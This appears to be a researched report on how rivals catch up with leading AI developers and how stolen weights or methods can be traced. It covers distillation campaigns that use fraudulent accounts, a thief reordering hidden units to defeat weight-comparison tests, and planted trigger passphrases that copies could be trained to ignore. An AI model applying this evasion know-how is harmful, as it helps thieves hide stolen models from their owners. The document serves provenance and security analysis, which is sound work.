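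Some news reports describe the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These figures are hard to convert into time, because when the leading models solve nearly every problem in a test, a rival can score within a few percentage points of them and still be many months behind on harder work.

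The estimates suggest that the best open and Chinese models have usually been two to ten months behind, and that the gap has not clearly narrowed or widened.

### The gap between internal and released models

All these lags start on the day a developer releases or announces a model, but a thief inside the company could take it earlier. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far the leading developers' internal models are ahead of their released ones. Epoch AI says its estimate might be too low because these developers do not always release their most capable models.

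Developers can have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it the following April. If the best open model is three months behind the best released model, and the leading developer has an internal model another four months ahead, a thief who stole the internal model would be seven months ahead of the best open model.

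The same applies to methods. A spy might learn that an approach works after the first successful experiment, earlier than a rival that waits for a release. But rivals also keep models private, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so the lag between two companies' internal models could be shorter or longer than the lag between their public releases.

### Published papers and staff moves

A rival that catches up quickly may have relied on resources it obtained legally. Cottier found that datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of methods each made it easier to build a model like GPT-3, even when nobody released the model. He estimated that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine, and thought that both delays probably slowed rivals significantly.

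The leading American companies now publish much less about their training methods. Chinese developers still publish a lot, which helps the American companies as well as other Chinese developers. Because both sides can copy published ideas, Epoch AI doubts that such copying does much to close the gap.

Researchers who change jobs take their experience with them, which is generally legal as long as they don't take or disclose trade secrets. Anthropic's founders included several people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, so the company started with much of the tacit knowledge that Meta had to develop or hire for. People also move from the largest labs to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

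Pay tends to draw researchers toward the leading American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and writes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Staff moves might therefore help the leaders more than the followers overall. But what rivals learn depends on what each person knows as well as how many people move. Nobody has estimated how much staff moves shorten the lag.

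### The distillation campaigns

Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which requires only the other model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

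| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", partly because details of the requests matched particular researchers or senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

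These are Anthropic's allegations, and it did not publish the records behind them. None of the three labs had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

Distillation is easier to detect than most thefts of methods because every request passes through the victim's servers, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges it recognised as distillation. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

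### How much distillation helped

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, was more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He judged that 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to DeepSeek's next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used to train the open model Olmo 3. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider it a crucial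 factor in what Chinese models can do.

One of Lambert's reasons is that a model learns poorly from some teacher models, so a developer has to work out which outputs help. Another is that reinforcement learning requires a model to train on its own attempts, which takes a lot of compute and can't be done by another model. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argued that distillation matters less as developers use more reinforcement learning. He added that Anthropic's Fable 5 probably came out too late to have contributed to the training of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

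*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also describes distillation as useful but far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would set the labs back temporarily and would most hurt independent companies that lack the data large technology firms have.

Epoch AI considered three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models, known as distillation. It found distillation the most convincing, and guessed that it could cut the compute needed severalfold, though not tenfold. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the outputs of its larger R1 model, the smaller model scored 72.6% on competition mathematics, close to R1's 79.8%. The gap was wider on difficult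 science questions, at 62.1% against 71.5%, which suggests that distillation transfers some skills more easily than others.

Both sides agree that distillation can improve a model but disagree about how many months it saves. Nobody has been able to settle this by comparing the same developer with and without distillation.

### Two readings of a short lag

A short lag could mean that secret methods hardly matter, because good researchers soon find them without help, or that they matter a great deal but rivals already get them through leaks. If a rival is four months behind, an outside observer can't tell whether it got there unaided or would have been 12 months behind without stolen methods.

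The two cases have opposite implications for security, because perfect protection for methods would leave the leader's advantage at four months in one and triple it in the other. The value of one more theft also differs from the combined value of all past thefts. A rival that already receives most of a competitor's ideas gains little from one more spy, even if it would fall far behind with no spies at all.

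A short lag is more surprising when the rival has much less compute. At the growth rates used earlier to estimate the value of a head start, a rival with the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute would be about ten months behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The comparison is rough because it covers total compute spending, not the compute for one model. Still, Chinese developers that are only three to eight months behind have probably made up some of the difference through better methods, distillation, rented chips or training aimed at popular benchmarks.

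Some evidence suggests that rivals caught up through independent work. DeepSeek had published its main algorithm before o1 appeared, and other teams reproduced R1's results within weeks from an incomplete description. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's ability to keep up mainly to the long experience of its researchers, who released their first GLM model in March 2021. A developer with that much experience has less need of stolen methods, although it could also make better use of them.

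There is much less direct evidence for leaks, but leaks are also much harder to see. Cottier left espionage out of his study because it did not seem to have played a part. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) include espionage and returning researchers among the things Chinese developers get from the United States, along with smuggled chips, distillation and purchased training environments. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is comparatively easy to stop. They ask how far behind Chinese developers would be without this help, which the public lag can't show.

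New restrictions might provide a partial test. In November 2026 the US government tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic did more to block distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the changes have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

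If the lag now grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth comes from losing chips and how much from losing distillation. Neither restriction stops a researcher from changing jobs or a spy from copying a training recipe. If the lag stays short, compute and distillation will therefore look less important, but the reason could still be either that methods are easy to rediscover or that they leak.

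## Experiments on what a training method is worth

Experiments can measure how much a particular method contributes, which catch-up times can't do because they also depend on chips, staff, distillation and luck. A researcher trains some models with the method and some without it, then compares how much compute each version needs to reach the same performance. The ratio is the method's compute multiplier, which Gundlach and colleagues call its compute-equivalent gain.

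### How to measure a multiplier

Suppose a team trains four models with its old recipe, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, and they score 40, 44, 48 and 52 on a test. The team then adds a new technique, and a model trained with 4 units scores 50. With the old recipe, each doubling of compute adds four points, so a score of 50 would take half a doubling more than 4 units, which is 4 × √2, or about 5.7 units. The multiplier is 5.7 divided by 4, or about 1.4.

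In practice, two runs of the same recipe can get different scores, so careful researchers repeat each run. They also have to tune the old recipe as thoroughly as the new one. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that compared Adam, an algorithm for adjusting weights, with SGD, the older algorithm it replaced. The study found only a very small gap on language models once SGD had the right settings, though researchers had long thought SGD was much worse. A stolen list of settings can therefore be as valuable as a stolen technique.

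Multipliers also shrink when a team combines techniques. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small language model at a time, and most of the changes gave a multiplier below 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network, predicted a combined multiplier of 21.7, but they measured only 7.9 when they tested everything together. A thief who already has a good recipe should therefore expect less from one more technique than the victim's measurement suggests.

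### Estimates of yearly progress

Most estimates of how fast methods improve come from statistics on existing models, because few people can afford to retrain a decade's worth of them. An early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated a roughly threefold yearly improvement, the figure that RAND uses.

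*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives the sixfold figure, combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, *C*. It assumes that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

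The result depends heavily on *k*. Taken individually, the two older Llama families would give yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold, and the newest would give twentyfold. The full range is 1 to 50, so the sixfold figure is more useful as a rough estimate than as an input to a calculation.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
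| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same years, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models, by benchmark scores | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | All training, including post-training | 10 (range 2 to 50) |

The last row is a best guess by one researcher, Anson Ho, who also worked on two of the other estimates. Ho points out a reason to doubt a tenfold yearly gain. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would have made training methods about a million times more efficient, but the two models' designs don't look that different. He thinks better data explains much of the gain, and a few changes that work best at large scale explain much of the rest.

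Similar estimates of algorithmic progress may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates, all between three- and fourfold a year. Two concern the fall in the cost of training, and the third concerns the fall in the cost of running a model, which the post attributes mostly to distillation. A thief who steals a training recipe saves on training but does not necessarily save on running the model.

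Followers may improve faster than leaders because they are trying to reach a level that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* proposes a far higher rate of progress for followers. A commenter on the post considered this an overestimate, but thought that a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was reasonable. The rate affects how long a stolen method stays useful. If the method saves a follower nine tenths of the compute, the follower would have achieved the same saving without theft in about 15 months at sixfold progress a year, or about seven months at 60-fold.

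### Anthropic's figures for 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in capability over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

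The K2 team's eight-chip server could do about 10²³ operations in a year, so 10²⁶ operations would take it roughly 1,000 years. A developer with 32,000 of the same chips could finish in three months. Several companies outside the leading group could assemble a cluster that large. If the figures are typical, a rival needs fewer chips to use stolen methods than outsiders had assumed.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called this bad news for proposals to limit the spread of AI by monitoring large clusters. One such proposal would have let developers publish their methods, on the grounds that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

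Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This makes a stolen recipe more valuable, since it saves the thief the compute that went into the experiments. If developers spend more on finding a recipe than on the final training run, the cost of that run understates what the thief gains.

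Anthropic has reasons to stress methods, since it promotes itself partly on the quality of its research and wants regulators to apply rules to smaller training runs. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the figures would hurt the company competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their data.

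### What pretraining experiments leave out

Most measured multipliers cover only pretraining, which the disclosures suggest leaves out a lot. 机器之心 lists the pretraining losses of several older OpenAI models next to their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
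| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Someone who already had a model like GPT-4o would therefore have gained more from OpenAI's post-training methods than from its next pretraining recipe.

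The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because reinforcement learning takes compute of its own and reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have, but made the models considerably more expensive to run. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same pretraining loss, but the score rose from 130 to 140.5.

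### Gains that appear only at large scale

A multiplier measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the network, might have a multiplier of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 in a run of 10²⁵.

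In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next, using better methods. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 10²⁶ operations, which puts the gain at a factor of 3.3. In a run of the old size, the new methods would give a gain of only 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies use the first calculation. If so, their figures overstate what a thief with a smaller cluster would gain, though not by much if the cluster is only a few times smaller.

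Gundlach and colleagues have the most direct evidence of such effects. They trained small models of various sizes using transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern in their 2024 paper and judged its effect negligible, but they inferred it from other people's models rather than running the two designs side by side, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

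Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and account for a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Researchers published both, so nobody needed to steal them. The next big change may not be published, since the leading companies now publish much less than they did then.

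Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute appear to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they have a constant advantage of about twofold over an ordinary transformer. A rival that already trains transformers would gain only the twofold advantage, so historical rates of progress can overstate how much it could still gain from theft.

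### What scale means for a thief with few chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the extreme case of scale dependence as a formula. The paper supposes that capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose a leader has 100 units of each and a thief has 10 units of each. The leader's capability is 10,000 and the thief's is 100. If the thief steals the leader's algorithms, *A* rises to 100, but the smaller of the two numbers is still 10, so the thief's capability remains 100. The theft pays off only when the thief gets more chips.

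The historical evidence doesn't support anything this severe for most thieves. The 3,360-fold gain applies to runs of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the K2 team's server could complete in roughly seven weeks. A thief with a single modern server could therefore get nearly all of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. It is still unknown whether methods developed since 2023 help only at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

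*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found so many large-scale methods because they were building ever larger clusters. A company with 100,000 chips has little reason to perfect a technique that works best on 50. A thief with 50 chips might therefore do better to study the work of academics and small companies, much of which is public, than to steal a large developer's methods.

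Scale dependence also makes some secrets more valuable to a well-equipped rival. Gundlach and colleagues note that a technique can look modest, or even harmful, in small tests and still be a large improvement in a big run. The only way to find out is to do the big run. A rival that learns the result from a spy avoids paying for that test and for tests of the techniques that failed.

### Experiments on data curation

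Researchers have also tested what better data is worth by keeping the training recipe the same and changing only the text. The best-known early project, DataComp-LM (2024), gave participants the same huge pool of web text and the same training code, and they competed to choose the best subset. The organisers' own dataset depended largely on a small classifier that picked out pages resembling good explanations and answers.

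According to Gundlach and colleagues, the organisers claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for that dataset. Most of the older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. A classifier of this kind is small compared with the text it selects, so someone who took it could rebuild much of the dataset from public web crawls.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared data with other methods. They collected a representative public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which the K2 team's server could finish in about an hour. They measured performance by the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

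At that size, the 2025 dataset had a multiplier of 12.0 over the 2019 one, and the 2025 recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. The benefits were mostly independent, so a new dataset improved models even when they were trained with an old recipe. This suggests that a thief who got only a developer's data pipeline could benefit without the rest of its methods.

Multiplying the two multipliers gives 44, but the joint improvement that Patel and Han report (1.57-fold a year for six years) comes to only about 15-fold, close to a third of that. Gundlach and colleagues found much the same shortfall when they combined their techniques.

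Patel and Han warn that their result may not apply to large models. A small model can absorb only a limited amount, so removing poor text helps it a lot. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, particularly if strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. Similarly, the K2 team's web-heavy mix overtook the others in extrapolations to larger models. Patel and Han also think better recipes matter mostly because they prevent crashes and unstable training, which makes large runs possible. A multiplier measured on small models barely reflects that benefit.

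For a thief with few chips, data curation is probably the most useful part of pretraining to steal. But all the datasets in the experiment are free to download, so the thief would gain only a secret pipeline's advantage over the best public one. Patel and Han measured a 1.51-fold gain a year from data. At that rate, a secret pipeline a year ahead of the public ones would cut the thief's compute by about a third. That could be an underestimate, because they didn't test synthetic text or examples written by paid experts. Leading developers use both, and the breach at Mercor may have exposed some expert-written examples.

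### Rebuilding a method from a description

These multipliers apply only if the thief gets the method working. That may be easy with stolen code, but if the thief has only notes, a slide or an overheard remark, someone has to turn the description back into code, which used to take an experienced engineer. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI agents can do this instead.

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, which researchers at Meta and several universities introduced in 2025, comes close to simulating this problem. It uses a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Over a series of records, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. For each of 19 records, an AI agent receives the previous record's code and has to reproduce the improvement that set the new one. It may also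 receive a hint in the form of pseudocode, a prose description or a short paper.

Since the chips stay the same, the time saved is close to a compute multiplier. Agents from early 2025 recovered less than a fifth of the human speed-up without hints, and the best of them recovered a little under half with the most detailed hints. The difference roughly measures what a stolen description was worth to an agent that already had working code. The agents may have missed the rest of the speed-up because the description left things out or because they implemented it badly.

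PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is harder because the agent starts with no code. It has to rebuild the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from the text, and a grader checks thousands of separate requirements. The best agent in the original study met 21% of them on average. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning reached only 41% after 48 hours, even though they had the complete published description.

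Those scores are now a poor guide to what agents can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems scored about 20% on CORE-Bench, a related test of reproducing the results of published research, and that they had saturated it 15 months later. CORE-Bench is easier than PaperBench because it supplies the original code, which the agent has to install and run correctly. It therefore resembles the theft of a code repository more than the theft of a description. *When AI builds itself* also reports that the evaluation group METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

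Anthropic evidently believes that descriptions alone can help a competitor. It gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material was prose in a report, not code, and Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies tend to be cautious about what they publish, so the redactions are weak evidence of how much the information would have helped.

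### Whether agents replace the missing skill

Libya failed to build centrifuges partly because it had nobody who could use what it had bought. A group that steals AI training code in 2026 can ask a coding agent to explain it, adapt it to different chips and fix what breaks. Open-weight models can do much of this without a company monitoring the requests. Coding agents also make short leaks more serious, because they can turn a leaked paragraph into a program that would otherwise need a hired expert to write.

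Agents help less with problems that appear only in big runs. Each run in the contest behind the speedrunning benchmark takes minutes on eight chips, so an agent can test one idea after another. When the K2 team had to choose a rollback point for its unstable flagship run, each wrong choice wasted a lot of compute on a large cluster. Success on short tasks is only indirect evidence that an agent would make such choices well, although logs from earlier runs would give it examples to work from.

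Agents also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a group with as much labour as a leading developer but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the leader's speed. If agents gave the group ten times as much labour, it would still progress at about 45% of the leader's speed. The exponents are rough, and running that many agents would occupy some of the group's chips.

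The formula describes discovery, but copying needs far fewer experiments because someone with a stolen recipe already knows which ideas worked. A group with agents but few chips most lacks the compute to discover methods, and stealing them makes up for that shortage. Agents make such a group better at using stolen methods, but not much better at inventing its own.

A rival with a large cluster, by contrast, can have its agents run the experiments. Patel and Han relay a remark by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by trying alternatives and measuring the results. If so, the agents that make stolen methods easier to use will also shorten the time those methods stay valuable, and this rival will have less reason to steal methods it can test with little compute. It would still gain from stealing methods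 that take a very large training run to verify.

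## Tracing stolen weights and stolen methods in a rival's model

A developer that misses a theft may still recognise what was stolen later, in a rival's model. It has a good chance of recognising stolen weights, because they keep accidental details of the original training run that no other run would reproduce. Stolen methods are hard to recognise, because a model trained with them shares only useful ideas with the original, and the rival might have had those ideas anyway.

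### Comparing two sets of weights

An examiner who has both models' weights can look for copying by comparing hidden units in the same positions. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of these units, small components that do similar work. Training starts from random numbers, so chance determines which unit takes on which function. Unit 5 in a copy will usually still resemble unit 5 in the original, but there is no reason to expect that resemblance in a model someone else trained from scratch.

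Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. Take the weights of the same layer from both models. Each row of numbers belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order.
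4. Calculate how likely such a close match would be by chance, and combine the results from all the layers.

The third step uses the rank correlation

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units. If their partners are units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, *r* is 0.9. If their partners are units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, *r* is −0.3. Five units are too few to prove anything, but a layer in the models that Zhu and colleagues tested has about 11,000.

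Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture to see which were related. The test linked all 69 related pairs, with a negligible probability that the matches were due to chance. On larger models, it also confirmed that the leaked Miqu model was derived from Llama 2. The examiner can choose the false alarm rate. With a threshold of one in a million, the test would wrongly link about one in a million unrelated pairs, if its assumptions about training hold.

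Further training does little to hide the link. The developers of one of the models copied it from Llama 2 and then trained it on 750 billion more tokens, over a third of the original amount, but the test still linked the two. Damaging the weights also does little to hide the link. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added random noise to part of a small Qwen model until its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50% to 27%, close to guessing. Their measure of lineage fell by only 0.2%.

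A thief could instead disguise the weights by reordering the hidden units, which would defeat the test described above without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which compares two parts of each layer that have to be reordered together. It still linked a copy to its original after they had replaced one of the copy's layers with a newly trained one. It has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms, although it behaved as if it had one on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

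Neither test would reveal stolen methods. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting points and data orders, and the tests correctly showed no link between them. The tests would also show no link if a rival copied a whole training recipe and ran it from a new starting point.

### Testing a model through its answers

A rival that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights private, so the victim can only send prompts to the model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to use a record the victim already has, the order of its own model's training texts. Models retain recent texts slightly better than earlier ones, and developers normally randomize the order.

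The victim samples its training texts and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. It then subtracts the score that an unrelated model gives the same text, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Finally, it checks whether texts that came later in its own model's training get higher adjusted scores. If the suspect model is unrelated, its scores should not follow this pattern, since it wasn't trained on the texts in that shuffled order.

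The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.1 would take about 3,000 texts to reduce the probability of a chance result to one in 100 million, and a correlation of 0.01 would take about 300,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues reached roughly that probability for all but six of 41 fine-tuned models. In three of the hardest cases, the test fell short of clear detection only after the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

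Further training weakens this signal, but asking the model more questions can partly make up for that. After 544 billion tokens of additional training, the test still detected one model's earlier data order, with a result that would occur by chance less than once in 10 billion times. After 2.3 trillion tokens of additional training on a similar model, the test needed four times as many query tokens, and its result would still occur by chance once in 10,000 times. Outsiders can't check the result unless the victim discloses at least part of its training order, which many companies would be reluctant to do.

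*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a simpler test that needs no training records. The test gives the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. It repeats this with unrelated models in place of the parent, and reports a link only if the parent matches the suspect significantly more often than every unrelated model does. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the reported links were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models.

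With more prompts, the test found more of the derived models but also produced more false accusations, because it began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. Training on similar data can cause such errors. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade the test.

*Witness Overlap* (2026) applied the same test to 176 models. The test wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs and missed 14 of 160 related ones. That is accurate enough to check a particular suspect, but less useful for searching the whole market. If a developer tested 10,000 unrelated models and one stolen copy, it should expect about four false matches, so any given match would have less than a one-in-five chance of being the stolen copy. Comparing weights could identify the stolen copy, if the developer could get the matched models' weights.

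The cheapest tests make more mistakes. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a colour, at a total cost of $34. Models favour different answers, so the pattern helps identify them. The method got 7.3% of comparisons wrong when the threshold was set to make false matches and missed matches equally common. Bruckner also found that one company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open Qwen model. A brand name may therefore not hide a model's origin from someone who can question the model, though the match doesn't show that anyone broke a licence.

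### Planted triggers

A developer can also prepare for a theft. Banerjee suggests training the model to give a particular response to a secret passphrase. If a thief later offers the model to the public, the developer can enter the passphrase and check for that response. This is quicker than analysing thousands of answers and easier to explain to a judge.

The training needn't make the model noticeably worse. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 52.2% on a broad knowledge test before researchers planted a trigger and 51.3% afterwards. It improved slightly on many of the other tests.

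Fine-tuning can make a planted mark harder to detect. *EverTracer* (2025) describes a mark made of records that the model memorises. After the marked model was fine-tuned further on one of three common datasets, the test detected 76% to 79% of these records, at a threshold that also wrongly flagged 5% of records the model had never seen. The test compared the suspect model with a second model trained on similar data, and without that comparison it detected only 12% to 16%.

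The developer also has to keep the passphrase secret from anyone who might steal the model, including its own staff. It should deposit a dated copy with an independent party, because a rival could otherwise argue that the developer had searched for a prompt that produced a strange answer. Once the developer reveals the passphrase in court, other thieves can train their copies to ignore it, so the developer may need several passphrases.

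### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a large language model. A few days later, a group called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group thought Huawei had converted Qwen into a mixture-of-experts model and then trained it further.

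Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer and compared the pattern across the layers of the two models. The average correlation was 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. They also showed that a Qwen model known to have gone through the same kind of conversion still resembled its original.

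Huawei's research lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis was later deleted from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. The deletion matters little as evidence because anyone could download both models and repeat the calculation.

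The accusers also pointed to a copyright notice naming the Qwen team in Huawei's released code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reports. Huawei replied that it had referred to other open-source code and followed the relevant rules, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's published code, but little evidence that it copied the weights, because a team can use someone else's code to train a model from scratch.

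Later studies of HonestAGI's measure had mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it correctly classified 99.6% of pairs on a benchmark of models with known origins. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that it often failed to distinguish independently developed models from different-sized models in the same series. The measure gave fine-tuned models and their originals scores of almost exactly 1, well above Pangu's 0.927. Pangu's lower score could be due to heavy retraining and a new architecture, or it could be a coincidence, since the measure reduces each layer to four numbers.

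The correlation was therefore a good reason to investigate but not proof. Zhang and Goldstein's own method calculates the probability of a chance match. They list Pangu among models "of unclear origin" and write that they did not design the method to accuse anyone. Huawei could have answered the charge more convincingly by releasing snapshots from the start of training, when a model trained from scratch is still close to random.

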